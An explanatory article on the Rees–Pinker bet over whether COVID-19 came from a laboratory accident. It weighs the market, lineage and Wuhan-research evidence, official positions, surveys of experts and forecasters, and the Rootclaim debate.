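Shortly before the deadline, Ridley asked both men what they thought had happened. Pinker said he would probably win, but put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6 and said he remained uncertain. In his letter he credits Ridley and the biologist Alina Chan with moving him towards the laboratory-leak view, and Peter Miller, who argues for a zoonotic origin, with some of the counter-arguments. Rees told Ridley that the "odds have tilted in favour of the lab-origin". He gave no number, so he may have meant that a laboratory origin was more likely than not, or only that it had become more likely.

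So Pinker won the bet even though he thought it somewhat more likely than not that the facts favoured Rees. Dividing the $400 according to Pinker's own estimate of the probabilities would have given Rees's charity $240 and Pinker's $160, but the rules of Long Bets do not allow such a split.

Pinker's position is consistent because he was answering two different questions, one about what had happened in Wuhan and one about what health agencies would say by a certain date. A worked example shows how much the answers can differ. The 0.6 is Pinker's, and the other numbers are illustrative.

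Pinker could think a laboratory origin 60 per cent likely and still be 97 per cent sure of winning. Suppose that if the virus came from a laboratory, there was a 5 per cent chance that two of the eleven agencies would say so in time, and that otherwise there was no chance. The probability of a Yes result was then 0.6 × 0.05, or 3 per cent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of the No result. A No had a probability of 0.95 if the virus came from a laboratory and 1 if it did not, so the revised credence in a laboratory origin is:

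(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.57 / 0.97 ≈ 0.59

On these numbers, the result that decided the bet should have lowered Pinker's credence by about one percentage point.

The answer depends on how likely it was that, if the virus came from a laboratory, two of the agencies would say so by the end of 2024. If that chance had been 50 per cent instead of 5, the same calculation would have taken Pinker from 0.6 to about 0.43. The No result should have brought him below one half only if he thought the chance was more than one in three. It is hard to see how it could have been that high, since the eleven agencies included a Chinese one and a defunct English one, and most of the rest showed no interest in the question.

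## What does the evidence on COVID-19's origin say about who was right?

The evidence favours Pinker, but not strongly enough to rule out that Rees was right. Most scientists who have given an opinion think a zoonotic origin is more likely, while several intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory origin. Nobody has found an infected source animal or produced a record showing that a laboratory had the virus before the outbreak.

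### Which origins would count as bioerror?

Rees was right if the virus, engineered or natural, escaped from a Wuhan laboratory. He was wrong if a trader or shopper caught it from an animal, even if the authorities policed the wildlife trade badly. He was also wrong if it arrived from abroad on frozen food, the explanation the Chinese government prefers.

The hard case is still a researcher infected while sampling bats. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by its scientific advisory group, classes this as a laboratory-related event. The Manifold prediction-market question *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* excludes it. For the bet, it seems better to include it, since the researcher would not have been near the bats without the research.

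A deliberate release would be bioterror and also make Rees right, but very few experts take the idea seriously. US intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

### The Huanan market

The case for a zoonotic origin centres on Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 papers in *Science* that found the earliest known cases formed a bull's-eye around the market. The biologist Michael Worobey, who worked on the papers, put the chance of a laboratory leak producing that pattern by coincidence at 1 in 10,000. A 2024 study in *Cell* placed the virus and susceptible animals in the same part of the market.

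Peter Miller, whose arguments Pinker had credited, made the same case in a public debate, which Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* summarises. Miller said that the first five confirmed patients were market vendors and that half of the next 40 had links to the market. Cases inside the market clustered in the corner with most of the wildlife stalls, including one that sold raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is about six miles from the market.

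The physicist Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, argues that the map of cases largely shows where officials looked. On 30 December 2019 they began screening for pneumonia patients with a link to the market, and the next day they searched the surrounding neighbourhood and nearby hospitals. If they could find patients only through a link to the market or a home near it, every patient they found without a link would live nearby, wherever the outbreak had begun. This fits the study's data, in which the 120 patients with no known link to the market typically lived about 70 per cent as far from it as the 35 with a link.

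Worobey and his colleague Florence Débarre answered an earlier version of this criticism with a model in which most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. In that model, patients with no link to the market can easily end up living closer to it than linked patients by chance. Weissman replies that they tested only whether unlinked patients could live closer, not how much closer. The model seldom produces a gap as large as the real one unless the virus spread in very short steps around the market. He accepts that the virus may have spread that way, but says that a tight local cluster could then form however it had reached the area.

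This is a good reason to distrust the map of home addresses. It weakens the argument from the first patients less, because officials did not start looking for market links until 30 December, as Miller pointed out. But the two sides also disagree about who those patients were. In a joint report, the WHO and China listed a man with no market link as falling ill on 8 December. Miller said that the man had gone to hospital that day with a dental problem and caught COVID-19 there a week later. His opponent answered that this account came from one anonymous interview, and that somebody without a known market link must still have infected the man.

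Miller also argued that the virus could not have been spreading for long. Cases doubled about every three and a half days, so an outbreak that began four weeks earlier would have had eight more doublings and 256 times as many cases. This argument holds only if the virus spread as fast before anyone noticed it as it did afterwards. Weissman cites unpublished Chinese records, reported by the *South China Morning Post*, that list a first case on 17 November and 266 patients in 2019, compared with 174 in the joint report. Miller said that later tests had cleared 92 suspected early patients, but these seem to be different people from the 92 who make up the gap between the two counts.

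The market cluster is weaker evidence that the outbreak began at the market if markets often become the first visible centre of outbreaks that began elsewhere. This happened in Beijing in 2020, when an outbreak centred on a wet market followed 56 days without a detected local case. Markets in Singapore, Thailand and India had similar clusters. Weissman admits that partial lockdowns had reduced the spread elsewhere in those cities, which made the markets stand out more.

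Suppose someone thinks both origins equally likely before hearing about the market, and gives a natural outbreak in Wuhan an even chance of first appearing there. If a laboratory outbreak had a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing there, they should lower their probability of a laboratory origin from 50 per cent to 0.02 per cent. If the chance was 1 in 10, they should lower it only to 17 per cent. The other market outbreaks are too few to give a reliable figure, but they make 1 in 10,000 look much too low.

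### Two lineages and no infected animal

Two early versions of the virus, lineages A and B, complicate the market account. They differ by two mutations, and A is closer to the related bat viruses. All eleven market-linked patients whose lineage is known had B, so supporters of a laboratory origin infer that A was already spreading elsewhere. Miller proposes instead that two infected animals passed the virus to people a few days apart, with B crossing first. Lineage A turned up in a neighbourhood next to the market and in one sample from the market.

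Weissman says the main paper supporting two separate crossings contains errors, and its result reverses when he corrects them. The market sample with lineage A dates from 1 January 2020, when both lineages had probably already spread across the city. If Weissman is right, the lineages are evidence against a market origin, but they provide little evidence about whether the virus first came from an animal somewhere else.

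A more general problem for a zoonotic origin is that researchers have not found the animal that would have passed the virus to people. Investigators took 457 samples from 188 animals at the market and found no virus. Chinese authorities reported more than 80,000 negative samples from suspected hosts. Researchers did find infected animals for SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. But the market closed on 1 January 2020, and nobody tested the live raccoon dogs that had been on sale there. The WHO group says investigators still need to trace the market's animals back to the farms and traders that supplied them.

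Swabs from the market's surfaces haven't settled the matter either. The virologist Jesse Bloom found that swabs with more of the virus did not tend to contain more DNA from any suspected host, although swabs with more of other animal coronaviruses did tend to contain more DNA from those viruses' hosts. Miller replied that the same analysis links the virus most closely to bass, which cannot catch it. He also noted that one infected raccoon dog would have been enough to start the outbreak.

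Even a complete refutation of the market account would not show that Rees was right. That would take positive evidence of an accident, because a farmer or trader could have caught the virus from an animal and carried it to Wuhan, where it then spread at the market. Weissman says his criticism has no direct bearing on zoonotic accounts that don't involve the market, although he thinks on other grounds that a laboratory origin is much more likely.

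### Research in Wuhan

The strongest such evidence is that the outbreak began in Wuhan, which has a major laboratory for bat coronaviruses but only about 1 per cent of China's population. Weissman adds that Wuhan's markets sold fewer than 10,000 live wild mammals a year, while one southern province sold over 18 million bamboo rats. On the other side, Ara reports a 2025 study that found the virus's path closely resembled that of SARS, with traders carrying infected animals hundreds of miles to city markets. An infection in a village may also die out before anyone notices it, so a first visible outbreak is more likely in a large city.

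A 2018 grant proposal makes the coincidence more suspicious. In it, scientists at the Wuhan institute and in the United States proposed adding a furin cleavage site to bat coronaviruses. A human enzyme can cut the spike protein at this site, which helps the virus infect cells in the airways. The COVID-19 virus has such a site. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur who argued for a laboratory origin in one session of the debate, said that none of the other 1,500 or so known viruses in its family has one.

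The funder rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the scientists did the work anyway. The WHO group found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution, since similar changes arise in coronaviruses in nature. This weakens the case for an engineered virus more than the case that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory. But if the virus was natural, the furin site is no reason to suspect a laboratory, and the case for an escape rests mainly on where the outbreak began.

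China's secrecy keeps the question open but does little to support Rees. The government has not given the WHO the health records of laboratory staff or the safety documents it asked for. On 3 January 2020 the central government ordered holders of patient samples to destroy them or send them to designated institutions. According to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025), the WHO has also asked for hundreds of early genetic sequences and more details of the animals on sale in Wuhan. China is therefore withholding evidence about both a laboratory origin and an animal origin. It has a motive to hide either, because the government blamed frozen food from abroad in an April 2025 white paper.

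In *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, the virologist who writes Rasmussen Retorts considers the evidence incompatible with every account of a laboratory origin proposed so far. This claim is too strong, because nobody outside China can check what the laboratories held.

### Official positions up to December 2026

| Body | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council | October 2021 | Zoonotic origin, low confidence |
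| One US intelligence agency | October 2021 | Laboratory origin, moderate confidence |
| Three other US intelligence agencies | October 2021 | Undecided |
| Republican-led US House subcommittee | December 2024 | Laboratory accident most likely |
| Democratic staff of a US House committee | Late 2024 | Both plausible |
| CIA | January 2025 | Laboratory origin, low confidence |
| German foreign intelligence service (BND) | 2020, made public in March 2025 | Laboratory origin, reportedly 80 to 95 per cent likely |
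| White House | 2025 | Laboratory origin |
| WHO advisory group | June 2025 | Zoonotic origin best supported, laboratory origin not ruled out |
| US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | June 2026 | Laboratory origin |

The intelligence assessments are hard to weigh because the agencies have not published most of their evidence. The German figure became public only when *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported it. Fortune (2025) notes that the CIA did not base its conclusion on new intelligence and began the review under President Biden, so the change of government in January 2025 does not explain it. The WHO group asked China, Germany and the United States for more information and did not get all of it. The group found nothing new or conclusive in the US intelligence reports of 2021 and 2023.

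Members of the WHO group also disagreed among themselves. One author objected to assessing a laboratory accident at all, three members asked not to be listed as authors, and another resigned two weeks before publication. Still, 23 of the original 27 members restated the group's conclusion in *Nature* in February 2026.

The US government took a firmer position that year. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) calls research at the Wuhan institute "widely viewed as the source" of the pandemic, though that view is not widely held among scientists who have answered surveys. According to The Washington Times (2026), ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents on 18 June, her last day in office. She presented them mainly as evidence about Anthony Fauci's conduct, which is a separate question from the virus's origin. At a Senate hearing in July, Fauci, who has long favoured a zoonotic origin,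 faced Senator Rand Paul, who blames a laboratory.

None of the eleven health agencies in the 2022 agreement appears to have endorsed a laboratory origin since the deadline. The WHO's advisers lean against one, although its director-general said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). Rees would probably still have lost the bet with two more years.

### What scientists and forecasters think

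Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 168 experts in 47 countries, mostly virologists and epidemiologists. On average, the experts put the probability of a zoonotic origin at 77 per cent and of a research accident at 21 per cent. The median for a zoonotic origin was higher, at 90 per cent, because a sceptical minority pulled the average down. One in five experts saw at least a 50 per cent chance that the origin was not zoonotic, and 51 per cent saw major gaps in the research.

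Only 15 per cent of the 1,138 experts invited completed the survey, and the organisers excluded countries without political freedom, including China. Virologists may also have a professional interest in clearing laboratories of blame, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of epidemiologists, who have less at stake.

Superforecasters gave almost the same answer. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), 54 of them put the probability of a zoonotic origin at 74 per cent, a research accident at 25 per cent and everything else at 1 per cent. The accident category included infections during fieldwork, so it matches a broad reading of bioerror. Ten of the 54 thought an accident was the most likely cause. After ten weeks of discussion, they still disagreed most about whether Chinese officials' behaviour pointed to a cover-up or was how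 an authoritarian government reacts to any crisis.

Pinker's credence of 0.6 in a laboratory origin was therefore more than twice the average in either group. The two groups are not fully independent, because the forecasters read the experts' papers and several had scientific or medical training. But both averages suggest a chance of between a fifth and a quarter that Rees was right, which is a reasonable estimate on the evidence above.

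### The Rootclaim debate

Others have bet far more than $400 on the same question. The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf runs Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to public controversies. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions, including that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, accepted, although the stake was a large part of his wealth.

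The two sides chose the judges together: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of three sessions, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. Both judges decided in Miller's favor in early 2024.

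Miller had expected a fair-minded judge to side with him 80 per cent of the time. If the two judges' errors were independent, the chance that both would go against him was 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. But they heard the same debate, so a poor performance could have lost him both votes, and the real risk was somewhere between 4 and 20 per cent.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the debate and the replies to it, including one from Wilf. The Money Illusion's *What do the smartest people think?* quotes Alexander's conclusion as "90-10 zoonosis".

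### Alexander's bet on the forecasters

Alexander also won $250,000 in a bet because polls of superforecasters had not shifted towards a laboratory origin. He kept the bet secret for two years so that publicity would not influence the outcome, and disclosed it on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. Miller won a similar amount in the same bet. Their opponents remain anonymous.

Alexander reasoned that decisive evidence about a controversial event seldom appears between four and six years after it. He would win if nothing changed, which gave him an advantage much like Pinker's under the 2022 agreement. If the starting point was Good Judgment's 2024 survey, his opponents needed the average estimate for a laboratory origin to rise from 25 per cent to more than 50 per cent. A rise to 40 per cent would have supported their view of the evidence, but they would still have lost the bet.

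### Judges, forecasters or agencies?

Judges have the great advantage that they must study the arguments and reach a decision, whereas a health agency can stay silent. The Rootclaim judges also heard each side answer the other, which few officials or survey respondents do. But two people are a very small sample, and the side that knows more detail and speaks better has an edge in a debate. Their verdict also predates Weissman's 2026 criticism.

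A poll of forecasters draws on more people, which reduces the effect of one person's mistake. It can also be anonymous, which protects respondents from political pressure. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions whose answers soon became known, and nobody can yet check their record on the origins of pandemics. They do respond to arguments. Their average probability of a zoonotic origin fell from 73 to 67 per cent after the survey's sponsor sent them questions and readings on both sides, but it had recovered by the end of the survey.

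Agency statements are the easiest of the three to verify but probably the least reliable guide to the facts, because the result depends heavily on which agencies are included. A poll would have suited Rees and Pinker better, especially if they had split the money in proportion to the average credence. With the 2024 superforecasters' figures, Rees's charity would have received about $100 of the $400 and Pinker's about $300.
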